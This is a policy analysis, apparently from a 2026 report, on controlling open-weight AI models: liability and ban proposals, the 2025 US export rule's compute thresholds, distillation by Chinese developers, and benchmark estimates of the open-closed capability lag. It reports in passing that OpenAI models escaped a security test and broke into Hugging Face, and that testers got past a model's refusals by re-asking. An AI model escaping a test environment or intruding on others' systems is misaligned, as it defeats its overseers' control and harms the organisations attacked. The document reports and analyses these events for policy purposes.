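The United States spent much of 2026 debating what it could do about Chinese models that anyone could download. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the White House had considered an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked the order. They also blocked a plan to put several Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that American firms need a licence to supply. The launch of K3 revived the debate, and Sharma writes that by September the administration was reportedly considering a hosting-liability order again.

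One clear advantage of liability over a list of files is that a government doesn't have to find every copy and can let the host decide whether the risk is worth taking. But a host can't honestly guarantee that trillions of weights contain no hidden malicious behaviour, and Senator Cotton's office concedes that auditing gives only limited assurance. For a cautious company, the proposed order could amount to a ban. The order also targets a different danger than a treaty on capabilities would. The host would pay if the model compromised its customers' security, whereas a treaty would be more concerned with customers who used the model to harm other people.

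An outright ban raises harder problems. In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Current American law provides little basis for a ban. Stout notes that an Entity List designation restricts exports to the listed company but does not stop an American from downloading its model. The president's emergency economic powers do not cover "informational materials", an exemption courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could change the statute, but a ban would still be difficult to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes enforcement as nearly impossible because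 companies can run the weights on private machines.

Sovereignty matters more for a treaty than for an American ban. Sharma reports that Malaysia and similar countries see Chinese open weights as technology they can control, since no supplier can withdraw the weights. If the United States and China agreed on a list of forbidden models, these countries could reasonably complain that the two main suppliers were deciding what everyone else may run.

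The industry replied on 24 July with the joint letter that Microsoft published, whose signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Uren gives an example from the same month, after OpenAI models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face. The safety filters of leading closed models hindered Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the attack, so it ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

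This is a good argument against banning open weights, but the letter does not discuss liability for hosting, which would still let a company host a model if it accepted the legal risk. Many signatories also earn money from the chips and cloud services that open-weight models run on. The other side has commercial interests too. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-weight developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban and favoured controls based on a model's capability and risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. A treaty that included China would presumably need such a standard, because Beijing would be very unlikely to agree to a list that named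 models by nationality.

The US government has not settled how to treat open-weight models after release. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models expressly does not cover open models once they are released, according to Axios' August report, *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress has been considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying to preserve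 access to these models.

China may restrict the supply of open models first. Beijing has proposed AI export controls that could cover the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now. Such controls could keep K3's successors inside China, but foreign users would still have K3.

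## How a list can set its threshold by the strongest released model

Anyone can obtain K3, so a government gains little by restricting a closed-weight model that is weaker than K3. A control list can allow for this by dropping each closed model once a freely available one matches it. The American export rule of January 2025 worked this way, and its drafters had to settle details that treaty drafters would also find difficult. Nobody ever enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026, eighteen months after the agency announced that it would.

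The main attraction of this design for a treaty is speed. A threshold defined by the strongest open-weight model moves whenever somebody releases a better one, whereas members who had to vote on every change to a list would usually be late.

### The formula

The rule's entry for weights, numbered 4E091, began with every model trained on at least 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, puts that at roughly double the most advanced models of the time. The entry then made two exceptions. Published weights never needed a licence, however many operations had gone into them. A closed-weight model didn't need one either if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to match the strongest published model. An exporter therefore needed a licence only if the weights were unpublished and

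C ≥ max(10^26, F)

where C is the number of operations used to train the model and F is the figure for the strongest open-weight model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined F as the number of operations somebody would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that does as well as the open-weight model on a combination of widely used benchmarks, or standard tests. F can therefore differ from the number of operations the developer actually used. It would be lower than that number if the developer had wasted half its computing power, and higher if the developer had used more efficient, unpublished methods.

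C covers all training, including fine-tuning. The rule's technical notes use the example of a simple network in which every calculation uses every weight. Passing one piece of data through N weights takes 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. With a trillion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text, that comes to 9 × 10^25, slightly under the starting threshold. A model like K3, which uses only a few of its experts at a time, needs far fewer operations than a simple network of the same size trained on the same data.

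### What one release can do overnight

Suppose the strongest open-weight model has an F of 8 × 10^25. That is below 10^26, so the threshold is 10^26. An American company wants to send a copy of its closed-weight model Birch, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, to a customer in Brazil. The company needs a licence, and officials will start from a presumption of refusal.

That night a foreign company releases a model called Elm. It used 5 × 10^26 operations, but published methods could have produced an equally good model with 4 × 10^26, so F rises to 4 × 10^26. The threshold rises with it, and by morning Birch no longer needs a licence.

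| Hypothetical model | Training operations | Licence needed before Elm's release | Licence needed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, closed | 6 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Birch, closed | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Cedar, closed | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Elm, released overnight | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

The table lists Elm as a model that once needed a licence, because the American rule also covered foreign weights if the developer had trained them on chips made with American technology. Elm's developer could avoid the rule altogether by publishing the weights.

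Birch's owner might still hesitate for a few weeks. It could classify its own model using guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security or a published opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise it had to ask the Bureau for a ruling. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) joked that the comparison might give exporters nightmares. A treaty body would have to do the same work for every member, and each decision about the strongest open model would release someone's product from control or keep it controlled.

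### Why the Commerce Department left open weights alone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security exempted weaker closed models from licensing because it thought nobody would bother to steal them. Anyone seeking to use AI against American security could download a better model, and so would have "no incentive to divert" the weaker one. Requiring licences for the weaker models would then burden American developers without protecting anything.

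This is mostly right about a terrorist group looking for a capable assistant, but less convincing about a spy or a criminal who wants to attack the company's own customers. An attacker with a copy of the weights can search privately for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, then use them on the version that a bank relies on. A mediocre model with many users could therefore be well worth stealing, so "no incentive" is too strong. Ordinary security law might address that problem better than a treaty on dangerous capabilities.

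The agency gave a different reason for exempting the open-weight models themselves. It knew of none trained on more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models, partly because their developers had less computing power and closed developers had better unpublished algorithms. It also thought open weights had large benefits. Small research groups could use them to study AI safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build many of the leading translation applications. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for risks. The agency concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

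That judgement rested on NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA asked how much risk open weights add to the risks of AI in general, and concluded that the government should not restrict them. But NTIA did not find open weights to be safe. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its warning that future capabilities are difficult to extrapolate from current evidence, and that measuring the added risks and benefits would be extremely hard even with perfect forecasts. NTIA wanted officials to gather evidence and prepare policy responses for different risk scenarios.

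The export rule turned this provisional finding into an exemption with no end date. Entry 4E091 had no provision to restore control if an open-weight model passed 10^26 operations or turned out to be dangerous. The agency promised to keep monitoring the risks, but it would have had to write a new rule to control such a model, and many people would already have had the model by then.

The agency hoped that controlling the remaining closed models would give it time to understand the risks of each generation and develop defences before the strongest weights spread around the world. Since open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, this design would not have given it much time.

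### How much further training a derived model may have

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the result private has an unpublished model. Without an allowance for this, modest fine-tuning could have turned an exempt model into a controlled one. The rule therefore let developers add a certain amount of training to published weights without needing a licence for the new version.

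Lawyers reported the amount differently. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* gives 10^25 operations or 10%, whichever is higher, while The National Law Review and Perkins Coie both give 2.5 × 10^25 or 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security added to the confusion by writing 2 × 10^25 in its introduction to the rule. But the introduction only explains the rule, and the figures that counted were those in Note 1 to entry 4E091, which are 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25%, whichever is higher. The 25% is a share of F, not of the training that the derived model itself received. The allowance was therefore

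max(2.5 × 10^25, F/4)

The two figures are equal when F is 10^26. The allowance stays at 2.5 × 10^25 up to that point, then grows with each stronger release. Elm's release would have raised the allowance to 10^26, which is as much additional private training as the rule originally allowed for an entire model.

A hospital adapting a model to read X-rays would never come near these limits, but a large developer could use them to avoid the control. Suppose it trains a base model on 4 × 10^26 operations with the best published methods and releases it, which makes F 4 × 10^26. It then adds 9 × 10^25 operations of private training on its best data, without releasing the result. The closed model's total of 4.9 × 10^26 operations is above the threshold, yet its owner can export it without a licence because the private training is within the allowance. Later rounds of training often account for much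 of a model's practical skill, so the closed version could be considerably more dangerous than the public one.

A tighter allowance would reduce this problem but make things somewhat harder for ordinary users. A better-targeted one might depend on the purpose of the extra training, but an official can't easily tell from an operation count whether a company trained its model to write invoices or to find software flaws.

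### Counting operations instead of measuring capability

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that it would exempt closed models "less powerful" than the strongest open one, but Note 2 to the entry compares the number of operations used to train them. If a closed developer has better methods than the published ones, its model could be exempt under the note despite being more powerful than the strongest open model. The agency believed that closed developers had such methods.

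Suppose Birch's developer gets twice as much from each operation as published methods allow. Birch then performs like a model trained by published methods with 6 × 10^26 operations, and is clearly stronger than Elm, whose F is 4 × 10^26. A thief would have good reason to prefer Birch, but it comes off the list because its developer used only 3 × 10^26 operations. An inefficient developer that used 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model weaker than Elm would still need a licence.

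The threshold, F, was also not supposed to come down. This would make sense for a threshold based on capability, since nobody can recall Elm, but F is a number of operations, and the number needed to match Elm falls whenever researchers publish a better way to train models. The rule ignored such improvements to give exporters certainty. A company that had legally sent a model abroad in March would not find in June that a new research paper had put the model back under control.

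That certainty has a drawback, because the threshold does not adjust as training methods improve. Suppose new methods halve the compute needed to match Elm, from 4 × 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^26. The threshold would stay at 4 × 10^26, so a company could use the new methods to train a closed model on 3.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice what matching Elm would then require, and export it freely. Each further improvement would let stronger closed models through. The fixed minimum of 10^26 has the same weakness, because models trained on that many operations get better every year.

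A treaty could compare test results and list a closed model only if it outperformed the best released one. This would match the reasoning about theft much better. But developers of advanced models set a computing budget before training, so they can tell in advance whether a rule based on the number of operations will apply. They learn the test results only afterwards, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Officials would also need access to the closed model, and its owner would have an interest in a low score.

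Operations are probably best used to decide which models to test. Note 2 used them to measure whether a closed model has fallen behind an open one, which they do poorly.

### One average for very different dangers

The rule had a single F, based on an average of widely used benchmarks. Suppose an open-weight model scores 90 in coding, 90 in mathematics and 30 in biology, for an average of 70. A closed model scores 60 in the first two and 75 in biology, for an average of 65. A list based on the average would remove the closed model from control because its average is lower. But no model available for download is as good at biology, so releasing it could give someone who wanted help with a pathogen more than they can already get.

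Such differences can have good reasons. A responsible developer might leave dangerous biology papers out of the training data before releasing a model that is otherwise excellent. If the threshold were based on a single average score, that release could remove controls from closed models whose developers had not left those papers out.

The starting threshold could also miss dangerous specialised models. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts design and make weapons. Such a model could be much smaller than a general-purpose chatbot and need far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The rule would then not have controlled it, even if its developer had kept it closed and no comparable model had been public.

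A treaty could fix this by setting a separate threshold for each danger. It would list a closed model that beat every released model in biology, cyberattacks or any other named domain, whatever its average. This would keep the logic of the original design, because someone seeking a particular skill would have no reason to steal a model that was no better at it than a free one. It would also keep more models on the list, because a model that is behind in most domains may still lead in one.

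Separate floors would be harder to run. Widely used benchmarks mostly test ordinary skills, so governments would need specialised tests, and they might not want to publish the questions. Members would then have to trust results they could not fully check. With public benchmarks, a developer can train a model on the questions, so a company that wanted to raise the threshold could release an otherwise unremarkable model that scored very well on the standard tests.

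### Releasing a model to escape the list

Any company or government can raise this threshold by releasing a strong enough model, without joining the treaty or consulting its members. If Moonshot had released K3 while the American rule was in force, and officials had judged it the strongest open-weight model, the Beijing company's business decision could have raised the American threshold that day.

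Under the American rule, most developers of closed-weight models had little reason to publish their weights just to avoid needing a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security put no new restrictions on selling access to models through applications and programming interfaces, so a company could serve foreign customers while keeping the weights in the United States. Publishing its best model would also have given competitors the product for free.

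A company could get a newer model off the list by publishing an older one, because C counts the operations a developer actually used, while F assumes published methods. Suppose Birch's owner has secret methods twice as efficient as published ones, and its newest model is Cedar. Birch took 3 × 10^26 operations, but anyone else would need 6 × 10^26 to match it, so publishing Birch raises F to 6 × 10^26. Cedar took 5 × 10^26 and therefore comes off the list, although it is much stronger than Birch or anything else available to the public. The more efficient a company's secret methods are, the more it can take off the list this way.

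The drafters could remove this oddity by measuring both models in the same way, but the wider incentive to publish would remain, and it could be much stronger under a treaty than under an export rule. If a treaty forbade anyone to hold listed weights, the owner of a finished model might have to choose between deleting it and publishing it. Publishing it would make it legal, along with every weaker closed model. A government that disliked the treaty could deliberately raise the threshold by paying a national laboratory to release a strong model.

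Developers already release models to win users or to hurt a competitor that charges for access, and each such release would raise the threshold even if no one had thought about the list.

The same American rule set its limits on chips by date, so releasing a model could not change them. Certain approved data-centre companies could install a set amount of computing power in each country, and this ceiling rose eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the figures to keep these companies about 12 months behind the largest training clusters.

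A treaty could also raise its threshold for weights on a fixed schedule. This would be predictable and hard to manipulate, but it would depend on a forecast of how fast open-weight models improve. If they improved faster than expected, the list would restrict closed models weaker than those anyone could download. If they improved more slowly, it would stop restricting closed models before any equivalent was public. A treaty could reduce the second risk by requiring officials to confirm, before each scheduled increase, that released models had caught up.

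### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

A list of controlled weights protects a closed model's capability only while no one can obtain that capability without the weights. Distillation bypasses the list because it requires only the model's answers. A developer can buy those answers, train a new model on them, and release it for anyone to download.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies took billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, from American models in millions of exchanges. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They got round geographical restrictions by using "transfer stations", grey-market services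 that forward requests and hide their origin. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another.

The agencies call distillation a legitimate research technique but object to its use to extract restricted capabilities in breach of the sellers' terms. They also describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, which the public advisory doesn't establish. The advisory lists the models each company allegedly used but doesn't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them. It also gets some dates wrong. It alleges that DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, before either was on sale. The advisory is better evidence that large-scale copying took place than of how much capability the copying transferred.

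K3 is the most awkward case for a moving threshold. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeat the White House's charge that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3. If that is right, some of Fable's ability went into a model that anyone can download. Under the formula, K3 would then have helped set the level below which American closed models no longer needed a licence. Copying a closed model through its interface could end the control on other closed models, and perhaps eventually on the copied model itself.

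The American rule addressed part of this problem. Normally C would include only the operations used to train the new model. But under a technical note to entry 4E091, if more than 10% of those operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to count all the operations used to train it.

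Suppose a company trains a closed model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and 15% of them involve unpublished answers from a model trained with 3 × 10^26. The total is at least 3.4 × 10^26, above the original threshold. If the share is only 8%, the total is 4 × 10^25 and the company needs no licence.

A developer could exploit that sharp boundary, or avoid the note by publishing the answers as a dataset, since it applied only to unpublished data. The wording is also unclear about a company that takes 6% of its training data from each of five models. This case is realistic, as the NSA, CISA and FBI list 18 models that Moonshot allegedly used. An inspector would also have to see the training data to know what share came from each model.

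The note's larger weakness is that it affected only closed models. A developer that published its distilled model needed no licence, no matter how many operations it had to count, and all six accused companies have released open-weight models. Extending the count to published models would not help much after their release. A treaty could apply the count to a finished distilled model before its developer published it, if the developer's government was willing to enforce the rule.

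Otherwise the defence has to start with the companies that sell access to the original models. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that these companies look for suspicious accounts, share their findings with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Stricter customer checks would also help, though they inconvenience honest buyers. If a company fails to stop the copying, its model's abilities may appear in a free download even though its own weights are still on the list.

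## How far released models trail the strongest closed ones

The longer open-weight models take to match a closed model, the longer a control on that closed model is worth having. Testers measure this lag by finding the first closed model that reached an open-weight model's score. In hacking, the danger they have studied most closely, the best open-weight models of 2026 have performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Estimates of the lag in general ability range from two to ten months, depending on the tests.

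### The AI Security Institute's hacking tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models.

The models first attempted 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen need only a general technical background, while the eight hardest normally require ten or more years of experience in security. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best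 closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

In a longer test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the strongest at hacking. V4-Pro therefore trailed by more than seven months on this test, but GLM-5.2 did better and so set the capability floor.

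AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. The evidence is better for the short tasks, which AISI chose so it could compare results with earlier years, than for the network attacks, which it tested in only a few scenarios. The simulated networks also had no defenders watching for an intruder, so a good score doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

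GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of the network attack and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. If planning was the problem, users could address it after release by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and breaks its work into smaller jobs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best scaffolds raised average success on one programming test by almost 40% in late 2024. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models in the July study, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

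Safeguards hardly got in the way. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again until it complied.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help if the weaker model fails by chance, but not if it can never get past a particular step.

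### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The July study could not show how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Moonshot's K3 had not yet matched them. It scored far below the leading American models in a joint British and American test that CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published in July. K3 did better on long attack scenarios from the security company Irregular. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on these scenarios at the end of 2025, and closed models first solved some in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 had solved some too, but that closed models were still much more reliable on the hardest tasks.

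K3.1 Pro came much closer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The company began selling access on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same. A steady lag should still concern a treaty body, because it means that released models are improving about as fast as the strongest closed ones.

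K3.1 Pro improved on K3 much more in some fields than in others. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro scored 67% on a test of coding agents, up from K3's 13%, and 64% on an index of hacking skills, up from 41%, but it gained only two points on a test of research physics. By Moonshot's own figures, it trails OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by about 30 points on scientific computing but beats it on ordinary coding. A treaty body measuring how far K3.1 Pro trails would therefore need to specify the field.

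### General ability

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag with an Artificial Analysis index that combines many tests, counting the days up to the publication of each model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64.

The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Estimates that compare release dates, as AISI's do, therefore measure the lag at its shortest.

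Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses the research organisation's own combined index, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Epoch AI compares the size of the gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On hacking alone, Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to the model in AISI's study, was six to seven months behind closed models in October. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2 and found its hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

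Some of the disagreement probably comes from developers training on the test questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models are four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. The private results are probably the better guide to what a model can do for an attacker with an unfamiliar problem.

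| Estimate | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | About 5 months |
| Barry | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability of K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
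| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

It is not clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had shortened in hacking, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it had grown slightly in general ability. Both changes are smaller than the differences between sets of tests.

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that customers can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Open-weight models therefore trail the best existing models, including private ones, by more than these estimates show.

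### The missing figure for biology

Nobody appears to have measured and published how far open models trail closed ones in biology, although the risk of a model helping someone with a pathogen is one of the main reasons to want a treaty. AISI's trends report shows how useful leading models had become by 2025, but it doesn't separate open from closed. Models began writing workable laboratory instructions in late 2024. Among people without a scientific background who tried to write instructions for recovering a virus, those using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable set, compared with those who had only the internet.

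If biology followed the same pattern as the other fields, open-weight models would have reached the late-2024 level sometime in 2025. This is only a guess, because a developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, which would lengthen the lag in this field alone. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison, but this is stronger evidence about how readily the model answers than about how good its answers are. Before setting a separate threshold for biology, a treaty body would have to measure what released models can already do.

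### How long a listing stays useful

Suppose open-weight developers match a closed model L months after its release, and officials take d months from release to put that model on the list. The listing is then useful for L − d months, or not at all if d is longer than L. If the lag is five months and the decision takes three, the listing is useful for two months.

If a treaty body updated its list only once a year, the average model would get much less than L months of useful listing. If companies release closed models evenly through the year, the wait for the next update ranges from zero to 12 months. The body lists a model in time only if the wait is shorter than L, which is true for a share L/12 of models (if L is at most 12). Those models get L/2 months of useful listing on average. The average across all models is therefore L²/24 months, counting those listed too late as zero.

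| Lag | Share of models listed before an equivalent is public | Average useful life over all models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33% | 0.7 months |
| 7 months | 58% | 2.0 months |
| 10 months | 83% | 4.2 months |

If released models trail the strongest closed ones by four months, a list updated yearly would miss two-thirds of the models it was meant to cover, and the average model would be controlled for about 20 days before a released model matched it. An automatic threshold like the one in the 2025 American rule avoids the wait for the next update because it applies as soon as a developer finishes training. It would also cover the months when a company tests a model privately before selling it.

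Even then, officials should not attribute all of L to the list. The owner of a closed model usually has its own reasons to keep the weights secret, so an open-weight equivalent would take about L months to appear with or without a list. Listing the model helps if it prevents a theft, sale or release during those months. Listing could lengthen L only by slowing open-weight developers, for instance by making distillation harder.

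L also depends on whom the treaty is meant to stop. K3.1 Pro needs several expensive chips to run at a useful speed. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Someone with only a gaming computer may therefore have to wait several months longer than a criminal group that can rent servers.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. A few months is long enough to fix a web browser but not to replace a hospital's old equipment. Even a browser is vulnerable until the fix reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

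In the same month, there was a run of critical software flaws that security staff called Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and cites reports that incident responders were under strain. The flaws suggest that defenders were already short of time, but they do not show that open-weight models were to blame.

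### The marginal-risk argument

Many defenders of open weights would judge a release only by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to those that already exist. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%. By that measure, the cuts kept the release from raising the level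 of hacking ability available in open models.

Artificial Analysis ranks the same models in the opposite order, giving K3.1 Pro 64% and V4.1-Flash 57% on its hacking index. On that measure, the release of K3.1 Pro did increase the hacking ability available to anyone, even though Moonshot had removed some material. Anyone who downloads the model can also fine-tune it on that kind of material. Maier (2026) pointed out at the time, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures before the weights came out.

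Critics of the marginal-risk argument reply that many small steps add up. Suppose a rule permits any release that scores no more than five points above the strongest open-weight model. Ten successive releases that each add four points would all pass, yet they would raise the top open-weight score by 40 points. Real steps can be larger. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, so the company's free offering improved by almost 48 points between July and November.

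The treaty could instead compare every release with a fixed starting point, in which case the second of those ten models would fail. But if a developer outside the treaty released a much stronger model, members would keep blocking models that added nothing to what their citizens could already download from abroad.

Points are also a poor measure of danger. A model must complete all 32 steps in AISI's network attack to take over the network, so one that stops at 30 has failed. A small gain near the end of such a sequence could matter more than a large one near the beginning.

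The best argument for allowing a release is that refusing it changes little if a rival will publish an equally strong model next month. This argument works well against a rule in one country but is less convincing against a treaty, which could bind the rival too. Few developers are able to release a model stronger than those already public. The strongest of these developers are Chinese, so a treaty that included China would cover most of the releases that matter.

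Each step also helps defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this with the view of Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, who calls it overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos has the stronger argument for organisations that are slow to update, but Delangue is probably right about a company like Hugging Face, which has skilled staff and its own hardware.

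### Whether open releases will continue

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, observers have repeatedly predicted that Beijing would make Chinese companies close their models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the companies kept releasing open-weight models. Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, reported that the head of Z.AI forecast in June 2026 that his company's GLM series would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos models before the first quarter of 2027. Moonshot reached that level before Z.AI did, at least on AISI's three new networks.

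China has practical reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe these releases as a response to the country's shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese founders think the shortage leaves China about two years behind the United States. Free models also give Chinese chipmakers something to design their products around. Outside China, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says open-weight models may keep catching up with closed ones, especially if governments and markets encourage them.

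The main argument that the gap will widen is based on Beijing's own security concerns. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release. Draft export controls followed, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats them as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks the country's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

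Cheung and Wang expect China to allow the free release of basic models, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive ones for use inside the country. That seems the most likely outcome, because it would let Beijing keep most of the commercial benefit. Earlier predictions of closure were wrong, but no draft regulation supported them. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights on schedule in November.

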